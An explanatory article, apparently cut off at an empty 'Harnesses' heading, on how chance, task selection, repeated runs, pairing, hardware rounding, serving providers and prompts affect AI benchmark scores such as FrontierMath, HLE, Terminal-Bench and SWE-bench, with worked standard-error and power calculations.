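# Noise and Confidence Calibration in Hard-Task AI Evaluations: When a Difference Between Model Versions Is Real

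## What a score on a very hard test is, and why scores differ by chance

AI developers and outside evaluators measure models with tests, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks whose answers a person or program can grade. A new version is usually released with a table comparing its scores with those of its predecessor and rivals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) notes that it is customary to print the best result in bold, but not necessarily to check whether chance could have produced the lead.

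*GPT-6 Astra*, the page OpenAI published to introduce that model in September 2026, reports FrontierMath Tier 4 scores of 83.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These scores work out to about 34 and 36 of 41 research-level mathematics problems. Between two versions of one model, the same gap would look like solid progress in a launch table, but it is a difference of only two problems. Judging whether the order would hold on a second try, or on a different 41 problems of the same kind, takes a few terms and one formula.

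### Tasks, runs and scores

A *task* (or item) is one question or assignment in a test. It usually earns 1 if the model solves it and 0 if not. On FrontierMath, a model gets 0 whether it submits a wrong answer or uses up its allowance of text before submitting one. A *run* is one complete attempt by a model at every task, and the *score* is the share of tasks solved, averaged over runs if there are several. Papers often write the score as pass@1 to distinguish it from figures such as pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten tries, which can overstate the ability of a model that is sometimes lucky. A *version* is one of several related models or settings being compared, such as a successor, a fine-tuned variant (one with extra training on narrower material), or the same model allowed to reason for longer before it answers.

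The reader of a score wants to know the model's true success rate on problems of this kind, which nobody can observe directly. Chance can make the score differ from that rate in two ways.

Scores vary by chance partly because language models choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds variation from the hardware, the environment in which an agent works and the grading procedure. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, describes two attempts by GPT-5 Pro at an earlier version with 48 private problems. The model solved six problems through its web app and six on Epoch's own software, but only four were the same. Some of that difference may have come from the different set-ups rather than chance. Six was a new record, one more than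 Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved, but Epoch AI noted that the lead was not statistically significant, meaning that by the usual standard it was too small to rule out luck.

The other source is the choice of tasks. The mathematicians who wrote these problems could have written others just as good, and a model strong in number theory would have done better on a set with more of it. Miller handles this by treating the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite pool of similar questions and defining the true score as the average over that pool. The pool is fictional, since nobody drew FrontierMath's problems at random, but it is useful because hardly anyone cares only about these 41 problems. A person choosing between two models wants to know how they will do on the next problem. Statisticians of AI tests call the first source prediction noise and the second data noise, and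 for a single run one formula covers both.

### The standard error

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured score and its true value because of chance. For tasks scored 0 or 1 it is

√( p(1 − p) / N )

where p is the score as a fraction and N is the number of tasks. The reasoning is short. A single task that a model solves with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to nothing at 0 and 1. Averaging over N independent tasks divides the variance by N, and the square root turns it back into the units of the score. With 100 tasks and a score of 50%, this gives √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

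A *confidence interval* is a range around the score, calculated from the standard error. For the usual 95% interval, Miller extends the range 1.96 standard errors above and below the score, which gives about 40% to 60% in the example. The 95% means that if people repeated the whole exercise many times, with fresh tasks and fresh attempts, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true value.

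On the 41 problems, a score of 34 has a standard error of 5.9 percentage points and a score of 36 has one of 5.1. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(5.9² + 5.1²), or about 7.8 points. The gap is 4.9 points, and a difference of that size would occur quite often between two models of equal ability. A task-by-task comparison on the same problems can be more precise than this rough calculation, sometimes much more, but a difference of two problems is little evidence under any method.

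Because of the square root in the formula, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often are not. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of 68 open mathematical problems, seven of which concern Sidon sets. Adamczewski and Bloom say that a single new insight might settle all seven, though they would find that surprising. Related tasks like these provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so the true standard error is larger than the formula gives. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that it was three times as large.

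### Noise and bias

The errors described so far are *noise*, which pushes a score up on some runs and down on others and averages out over enough repetitions. *Bias* is error that pushes the score in the same direction every time. Suppose the answer key is wrong on four of the 41 problems. A model that solves every problem correctly will score 37 out of 41, or 90%, on every run. More runs will narrow the confidence interval around 90% without moving it closer to 100%. A standard error measures only noise, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the score is right.

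Noise can also become bias when only the best score is reported. OpenAI's launch table gives each model's maximum score at any reasoning effort. If two effort settings are equally good and each score has an independent error of 5 points, the higher score will on average be 2.8 points above the true value, because it tends to be the one that chance raised more. The excess grows with more settings. Such biases are most dangerous to a comparison when they affect only one model. They do less harm when both models were tested at the same number of settings, or when a faulty answer key lowers both scores equally.

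Some tests also ask the model to state the probability that each of its answers is right. *Calibration* is agreement between this stated confidence and accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers a model gives at 70% confidence should be right. A model with a low score can still be perfectly calibrated if it states suitably low confidence. Chance affects measured calibration just as it affects scores. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers at 70% confidence will get 64 or fewer right more than one time in ten, and may then look overconfident.

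### Five tests

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, each with a short, closed answer. Scale Labs built the test with the Center for AI Safety. According to its leaderboard, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, 24% of the questions are multiple choice and 14% need the model to read an image. Models also state their confidence. The top entry scored 54.8%, plus or minus 1.94 points. The formula above gives a margin of 1.95 points.

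*FrontierMath* consists of original problems by expert mathematicians, each of which would take a researcher hours or days. The model returns its answer as a small computer program, so grading is automatic. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* currently lists 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, the hardest. Twelve of the 338 are public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the private ones, which is where the 41 comes from.

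*Terminal-Bench* tests agents (models that act through software tools) on tasks at a computer's command line. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated software environment, a set of automatic checks and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Typical tasks include compiling code, training a model or repairing a broken system. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first with 67.2% in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*.

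*SWE-bench Verified* has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a real report of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Digital Applied (2026) found a top reported score of 95.0% in June 2026, on a leaderboard where 99 of 100 entries were self-reported. *SWE-Bench Pro*, from Scale AI, is a harder test of the same type. Its public set has 731 tasks, according to Morph, a company that sells coding tools.

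These sizes alone determine much of what each test can detect. The table applies the formula to a single run at a score of 50%, where the standard error is largest.

| Test | Tasks | Worth of one task | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 2,500 | 0.04 points | 1.0 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 731 | 0.14 points | 1.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.2 points | 2.2 points |
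| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, private | 285 | 0.35 points | 3.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 1.5 points | 6.2 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, private | 41 | 2.4 points | 7.8 points |

### Why very hard tests suffer most

The hardest tests tend to be the shortest, because a problem that takes an expert days to solve also takes an expert a long time to write and check. With so few problems, even a very large gap can be hard to distinguish from chance. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems in one part of Tier 4 and 55% of the 20 problems in another. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to the first part but not the second, so the difference is the opposite of what one would expect if access had raised the score. Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant, but at this size the result depends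 on the method. The rough formula puts a 30-point gap just outside the range of chance, while an exact count of the possible outcomes puts it just inside.

Repeating the test would help, but repetition is expensive when each task is long. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows an agent eight hours per task. On its leaderboard run, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge for use), while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model one attempt. They allowed each model $300 and 72 hours per problem, so a single run over their 68 problems could cost $20,400.

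Their results also include scores near zero, where the formula breaks down. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems, and the four other models scored 0%. For a score of zero, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the measurement were perfect. For two out of 68, it gives a 95% interval from about −1% to 7%, which includes impossible values. The formula fails because it relies on an approximation that needs a fair number of both successes and failures. Calculating the probability directly is more useful. A model with a true success rate of 4.3% would still solve none of the 68 problems one time in twenty. So a score of zero is compatible with a true rate higher than the leader's measured 3%, and the leader's first place depends on just two problems.

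Errors in answer keys are the remaining weakness, and they add bias as well as noise to scores. Few people can check the solution to a research-level problem, so mistakes survive. Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid answer keys by requiring proofs that a computer can verify, but this also tests a model's skill at writing such proofs, not only its mathematics.

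Evaluators accept all this because easier tests stop separating good models from better ones. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where both scored around 80%, but 12.7 points apart on the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0. A test has *saturated* when nearly every model passes it, which can happen quickly. When FrontierMath launched in late 2024, Epoch AI found that the best models solved less than 2% of it. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on Tier 4. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 problems in the revised set (98%), so any successor can improve on it by at most one problem.

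"Hard" therefore always means hard for the models of a particular date. Contributors to HLE submitted more than 70,000 questions, and a question went to human reviewers only if several leading models of the time failed it or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than guessing. About 13,000 questions met this standard and went on to human review.

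## How many tasks and repeated runs a comparison needs

An evaluator can make a comparison more precise by adding tasks or repeating the run. New tasks for very hard tests are scarce, so repeating the run is usually easier. But repetition reduces only the chance error from variation between runs, not the chance error from which tasks were selected. Whether the error from task selection matters depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude.

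### These tasks, or the ability behind them

If we claim only that version B solves more of these 50 tasks than version A, the tasks stay the same when the test is repeated. The only chance error is then prediction noise, the variation between attempts at the same task. A claim that B is better at tasks of this kind must also hold for a different sample of 50 tasks, so it is also subject to data noise, the variation between samples of tasks. Prediction noise and data noise together make up the *total noise*.

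Sometimes the narrow claim is the right one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives as examples a driving theory test with published questions and important open problems, where the answers are the goal. But most comparisons are about the broad claim, and an error bar that covers only prediction noise is too short for that. Wang finds this mistake in the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench.

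Prediction noise alone can produce an apparent improvement. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-bench Verified with two kinds of agent software and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. It looked in different places with its first commands, and only the second run solved the task.

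At the median level of noise in these experiments, detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each version, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. Every run used the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so 36 runs can show that version B is a point better on those tasks, but not that it would be better on another 500 Python bugs.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose a model solves task i with probability p_i on each attempt. Chance enters in two steps: the draw of a task fixes p_i, and then the attempt succeeds or fails. The law of total variance adds up the two contributions:

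total variance = variance of p_i across tasks + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

The first term is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance. If p is the average of all the p_i, the first term equals the average of p_i² minus p², and the second equals p minus the average of p_i². Adding them cancels the average of p_i² and leaves p − p², which is the p(1 − p) in the usual standard error of a single run. So the usual formula includes both kinds of noise but cannot separate them.

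Averaging over K runs divides the prediction variance by K but doesn't change the data variance. Suppose a model averages 50% on a test. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, all the variance is data variance, and repeating the run changes nothing. If it has an even chance of solving each task, all the variance is prediction variance.

In a comparison, what matters is the difference between the two versions' results on the same task. Its variance is

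Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If the tasks that are hard for A are also hard for B, the covariance is positive and the difference varies less than it would between two unrelated tests. A *paired comparison*, which goes task by task, benefits from this, while a comparison of the two overall scores throws the last term away.

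On any one task, the random choices of A do not affect those of B, so the covariance comes entirely from shared difficulty. Pairing therefore reduces data noise and leaves prediction noise alone, and averaging over runs does the reverse. Let D be the paired data variance, with the covariance already subtracted, and P the paired prediction variance, which is the sum of the two versions' own. With N tasks and K runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

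√( (D + P/K) / N )

For the narrow claim about these exact tasks, D drops out.

*OpenGameEval* (2026) tests 13 models on 84 programming tasks in a game engine. For the median pair of models, the smallest gap that the test would usually detect is 9.2 points with pairing and 18.3 points without it. Halving the error normally takes four times as many tasks, so pairing reduces the error about as much as adding 250 tasks would, and it only requires keeping the results for each task.

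With one run of each version, D + P equals the share of *discordant* tasks, those that one version solves and the other does not, minus the square of the gap in score. For example, GPT-5 Pro attempted the earlier FrontierMath Tier 4 twice, though with different set-ups. Each attempt solved 6 of 48 problems, and Epoch AI counted eight different problems solved across the two. The gap in score is therefore zero, but four problems are discordant, two in each direction. The paired variance is 4/48, or 0.083, and the standard error is √(0.083/48), or 4.2 points, which is equivalent to two problems.

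If the two set-ups were equivalent, D is zero and all of this is prediction noise. Two attempts by the same model would then typically differ by about two problems, which is more than GPT-5 Pro's one-problem lead over the previous record.

### Which noise is larger

Wang collected question-by-question results for many models on many tests and calculated the paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models, covering every pair that took the same test. Where a model had answered each question several times, Wang could also split the noise into its two parts. The richest data came from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, with around 1,000 answers from each model to each question.

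The total paired noise was highly predictable from the models' scores. For planning a test, it is more useful to know that paired prediction noise is usually larger than paired data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so D was less than a quarter of P. Wang's explanation is that current models learn from similar data by similar methods, and the same questions are hard for them. The covariance removes most of the data noise, while each model's answers still vary between attempts.

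HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming tasks, shows what this means in points. Wang gives these approximate values for typical pairs of models at a score of around 50%:

| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per task | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
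| Paired, one answer per task | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired and averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The first row follows from the usual formula. The standard error is 3.9 points for each score and 5.5 for the difference, and 1.96 times 5.5 is 10.8. Pairing or averaging alone gives a modest improvement, because pairing removes only the noise from task difficulty and averaging reduces only the noise between runs. Using both makes it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

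A second example compares two training runs, A and B, that started from the same model, with progress measured on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. B scored higher than A throughout. Wang then redrew the 500 tasks at random many times, allowing repeats, to see how often B would stay ahead. Without pairing, the difference could not be distinguished from noise. With pairing and one answer per task, B led by 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. When Wang also averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved states of the model during training), the lead grew to 3.5 standard errors. The averaged result compares stretches of training rather than single finished models, which is the comparison a researcher needs when choosing between two training methods.

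Data noise was only about a sixth of prediction noise in that example, which makes it an unusually good case for averaging. A comparison between two versions with a common ancestor is likely to resemble that example more than a comparison between models from rival companies would. Wang's data come only from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, and the analysis does not correct for groups of related questions.

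The balance also depends on *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Miller had warned of this in theory. For example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly might be spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so chances above one half become 1 and the rest become 0. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

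Setting the temperature to 0 does not make an agent repeatable in practice. Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation between runs, which they attribute partly to rounding and to how servers process requests together. The setting also changed the share of tasks solved. With one kind of agent software, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

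### Power, and a budget for 50 tasks

If a test has 50 tasks and both versions score about 50%, an unpaired comparison of single runs has a standard error of 10 points. If the paired data variance D is 0.03 and the paired prediction variance P is 0.12, pairing reduces the standard error to √((0.03 + 0.12)/50), or 5.5 points. With 4 runs of each version it is 3.5 points, and with 16 runs it is 2.7. More runs cannot reduce it below √(0.03/50), or 2.4 points.

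Whether 3.5 points is good enough depends on the size of the gap the evaluator hopes to find. *Power* is the probability that a comparison detects a true difference of a given size. Detecting it usually means that the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap will exceed that threshold about half the time, so the power is only about 50%.

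Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A normally distributed measurement falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20% of the time, so the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors. The *minimum detectable difference* at 80% power is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

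| Runs of each version | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference | Standard error for these exact tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 points | 15.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 4 | 3.5 points | 9.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 16 | 2.7 points | 7.7 points | 1.2 points |
| No limit | 2.4 points | 6.9 points | 0 points |

Launch tables often show gaps of about 3 points. A single run on these 50 tasks has so little statistical power that a true gap of that size would reach significance less than one time in ten. When it did, the measured gap would be at least 10.7 points, more than three times the true gap.

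Solving the formula for the number of tasks shows that, with these variances, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,300 tasks with one run of each version, about 330 with 16 runs of each, and about 260 even with unlimited runs. Miller reaches similar numbers with different assumptions. In one example, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference on 198 questions from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In another, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions even without prediction noise. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, far more than FrontierMath Tier 4 or Terminal-Bench has.

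An evaluator can estimate D and P from a small trial, but this takes at least two runs of each version, because a single run gives only their sum. An easy mistake is to estimate prediction noise from the spread of a few overall scores. In an example from Wang with 100 tasks and five runs, that estimate has 500 times the variance of one made by measuring the variation on each task and then averaging.

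The other mistake is to use the variance of the task averages as the data variance, D. Those averages still contain prediction noise. In the 50-task example with five runs, their variance would be 0.03 + 0.12/5 = 0.054, nearly twice the true D of 0.03. Subtracting the estimate of P/K corrects this.

### More tasks or more runs

Sixteen runs of 50 tasks require 800 attempts per version. A single run of 200 tasks would give the same standard error, 2.7 points, with a quarter of the attempts, and a single run of 800 tasks would reduce it to 1.4 points. If new tasks were free, the only reason to repeat any of them would be to measure how large each kind of noise is.

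Hard tasks are far from free. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the number of runs that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget. Adapted to a paired comparison, it is

√( (P × cost of a new task) / (D × cost of one attempt by each version) )

In the 50-task example, P/D is 4. If writing and checking a new task costs 25 times as much as one attempt by each version, the best number of runs is √(25 × 4), or 10. The exact number of runs matters little. In their data, Zhou and colleagues found that five runs gave an interval only 1.3% wider than the best number of runs would, even if problems cost ten times as much as they had assumed.

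Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. Their main result, which at first seems to contradict Wang, is that even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval around a score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed either all five runs or none.

The low temperature, 0.3 for most of the models, explains part of this. The main reason is that these figures describe one model's score, while Wang's describe differences between scores. In the 50-task example, suppose each version scores about 50% and contributes half of the difference's prediction variance. Each version's variance is then 0.25, of which 0.06 is prediction noise. Unlimited runs would remove that noise, reducing the variance to 0.19 and narrowing the interval around the score by 13%. In the paired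 difference, most of the data noise cancels, so unlimited runs would cut the variance from 0.15 to 0.03 and narrow the interval by 55%.

Zhou and colleagues warn against treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results. An interval calculated that way was about half as wide as it should have been for a broad claim about ability. For a claim about only these 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as it should have been, because it counted stable differences in difficulty between problems as noise.

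Repeating runs can also change how models rank. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, in two languages and with two prompt styles. In 10 of 12 single-run rankings, at least one pair of models was in the opposite order from the ranking based on all three runs. Averaging two runs removed about 83% of these reversals, although the standard error fell by only about 5% from one run to three.

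This is weaker evidence for repetition than it seems. Eight models form 28 pairs, and a ranking counted as unstable if even one pair of nearly equal models swapped places. The rankings were also compared against a three-run ranking that included the same runs, so agreement had to improve as runs were added. Using three runs instead of one did not change which differences were statistically significant. The second run mostly settled the order of models that the test could not reliably tell apart.

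For the narrow claim, an evaluator can save money by repeating only some tasks. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget for only 1,100 of the 4,400 attempts. Its method runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If few of the repeated tasks change their result, the remaining runs would probably give similar results, so the interval can be narrower. The interval was narrower on average than with 1,100 attempts picked at random in 15 of 16 model set-ups, by a median of 30.6%. Running every task once with no repeats may give an equally accurate score, but the evaluator would have no way to confirm that accuracy.

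An average over runs also doesn't suit every use. Wang imagines a model A that solves each task 10% of the time and a model B that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But a user who can check answers reliably and make many attempts will eventually solve every task with A and only half with B.

### Gaps that published tests cannot resolve

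*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) provides the best direct check of how often leaderboard gaps are large enough for the tests to detect reliably. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculated how many tasks a paired comparison would need to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power, and called the pair unresolved if the test had fewer.

One set of data covered five small open models on four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which makes 40 comparisons. Eleven were unresolved, and they were all among the smaller gaps:

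| Gap between the models | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

The other set covered the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking were still unresolved, and the number rose to six when Kotawala allowed for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But the gap came largely from particular subjects, so a different mix of subjects could have changed it considerably. Allowing for the grouping raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test has.

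Two models can differ significantly and still count as unresolved, because the standard requires a measured gap of at least 2.8 standard errors, while the usual significance test requires only 1.96. On HellaSwag, one of the four benchmarks, two models were 0.46 points apart over 10,042 questions. That difference was barely significant under one common significance test and just short of significant under another. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about twice as many questions.

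Kotawala also describes an easy mistake that makes a planned test too small. Several common calculators give the sample size for unpaired groups, and a user may try to adjust the result for pairing by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two versions. With three of the five tools examined, this counts the variance of only one version instead of both. For versions that score 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 tasks instead of the correct 1,028.

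Very hard tests have far fewer tasks than MMLU-Pro, and some recent papers state how large a difference must be for them to detect it. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) compares ways of controlling AI agents on 60 tasks per test. The exact paired test can find a significant difference only if two methods get different results on at least six tasks, all favoring the same method, which is a difference of 10 percentage points. A change that fixed 5% of tasks and broke none would have been detected about 7.9% of the time, and detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks.

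*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. On its 45 hardest tasks, two runs disagree so rarely that the comparison cannot reach 80% power, however large the difference. Power would reach at most 62%, and only if every task on which the runs disagree favoured the same harness. On the full set of 447 tasks, the minimum detectable difference is 5.2 points.

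Comparing many versions at once requires more tasks, because some of the many pairs will differ by luck. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) makes 78 comparisons. At its strictest level, the paper's correction for multiple comparisons raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 4.26, so detecting the same gap takes about 2.3 times as many tasks.

### Whether harder tasks need fewer samples

Leading tests of AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. Wang suggests that people accept such small tests because a model won't find the proof of an open problem by chance, as it might the answer to a multiple-choice question. People therefore don't object to the sample size when a model solves even one important open problem.

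A correct proof shows that a model can solve that problem, but a comparison between versions needs more evidence. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test of open problems, GPT-6 Astra's two proofs are real achievements. But its lead over any one of its rivals, which solved none, consists of two discordant tasks, meaning tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. If two models were equally capable, two discordant tasks would both favor the same model half the time.

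A solved problem is also such strong evidence only because success was so unlikely. As Wang points out, models usually fail problems that hard, and when both versions fail, the result doesn't show which is better. Once models start to solve some of the problems, chance again affects which ones they solve in a given run.

Tasks with answers that can't be guessed still produce a lot of prediction noise. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the private problems in Tiers 1–3 of the original test, where answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems (about 85) in a single run and 46% (134) at least once over all 32 runs. A typical run therefore failed on about 49 problems that GPT-5 solved in another run. Other problems seemed to be out of reach. Epoch AI picked ten that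 GPT-5 had never solved, tried each 100 more times and got no solution.

Low scores have small standard errors in percentage points, but the differences between them are small too. Suppose a new version doubles the old version's score, from 2% of tasks to 4%. Detecting that difference with one run of each version takes nearly 400 tasks even if the new version solves everything the old one did, and more than 1,100 if their successes are unrelated.

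Harder tasks can also reduce the number needed by widening the gap between versions, because the required number falls with the square of that gap. If the gaps of 4.9 and 12.7 points between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0 are accurate, and the paired variance is the same on both tests, an evaluator needs only about a seventh as many tasks from the harder 3.0 to separate the two models. This is a good reason to prefer hard tests, but the reduction depends on how far apart the versions are on the tasks, which an evaluator has to measure.

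Wang's other remedy is to learn more from each task. An agent may work for hours and produce only a single pass or fail. A human interviewer with only a few hard problems, by contrast, looks at how the candidate solved them and whether the candidate had memorised the solutions.

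## Differences caused by machines, agent software, prompts and graders

A model's score also depends on the provider's servers that run it, the prompt that describes the task, the harness that passes its commands to a computer with limited memory and time, and the grader that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same. The calculations so far attribute each result to the model alone.

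More runs average out noise, which varies at random from run to run, but they don't remove the bias that arises when a setting suits one version better in every run.

### Model serving, and why temperature 0 is not deterministic

At temperature 0 a model always chooses its most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

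Rounding causes some of these differences. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. How the server splits these sums among its processor cores depends on the batch size (the number of requests it handles together), which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

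Thinking Machines rejects, for ordinary use of a model, the common explanation that outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The same calculation repeated on the same chip gives exactly the same result. When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but that software took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test.

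Rounding in a model's arithmetic can change its score a lot on a small test. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's score on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three problems. The standard deviation was 1 point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared on both tests.

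Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" was more probable than "have" in one set-up (49.75% to 43.91%) but less probable by 0.01 percentage points in another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, and that it also changes the text at temperatures above 0.

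One changed token can change the outcome, because the model generates each later token based on all the text before it. An agent may then run a different command, see different output and follow a different plan. In the 60,000 attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues recorded, pairs of runs on the same task typically split within the first 1% of the text. The two runs that split at "search" and "check" both used temperature 0. The first run found the right file but put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program.

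Temperature 0 delays the split without making scores steadier. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler of the two harnesses, the median split came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. The widest range of scores over ten runs, from 60.6% to 66.6%, came from a model at temperature 0. At temperature 0, the standard deviation of the score did not fall for any of the six pairings of model and harness, and it rose for four. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

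Rounding should not favor right answers over wrong ones, so averaging over runs should remove most of its effect. A provider's faults are a bigger problem because they can lower the score in every run. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, and averaged four runs each. Every model's score varied by provider. Some providers returned empty or incomplete answers, some enforced a lower length limit than they advertised, and some refused requests that came too quickly, which Epoch AI counted as failures in this experiment. One provider did not receive the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss-120b from an intermediary service, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator using that provider might have concluded that extra reasoning did not improve the model's performance.

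Providers were also noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then a new model, than established ones such as Qwen3. Epoch AI says this is typical of new releases, whose bugs providers fix over time. A new version tested in its first week can therefore look worse than it is when compared with a predecessor whose bugs providers have had months to fix.

The programming interface can also affect scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between its own interface and the standard one that most providers support.

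### Prompts

Evaluators often write their own prompts for the same test. Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found four different prompts, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI changed nothing.

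This is weak evidence that prompts don't matter. With 198 questions and scores in this range, the standard error of an unpaired difference between two single runs is about 4 points, so a prompt effect of several points could easily go undetected. Epoch AI thinks prompts usually have a small effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests like this one, but can have a large effect on agents.

### Harnesses

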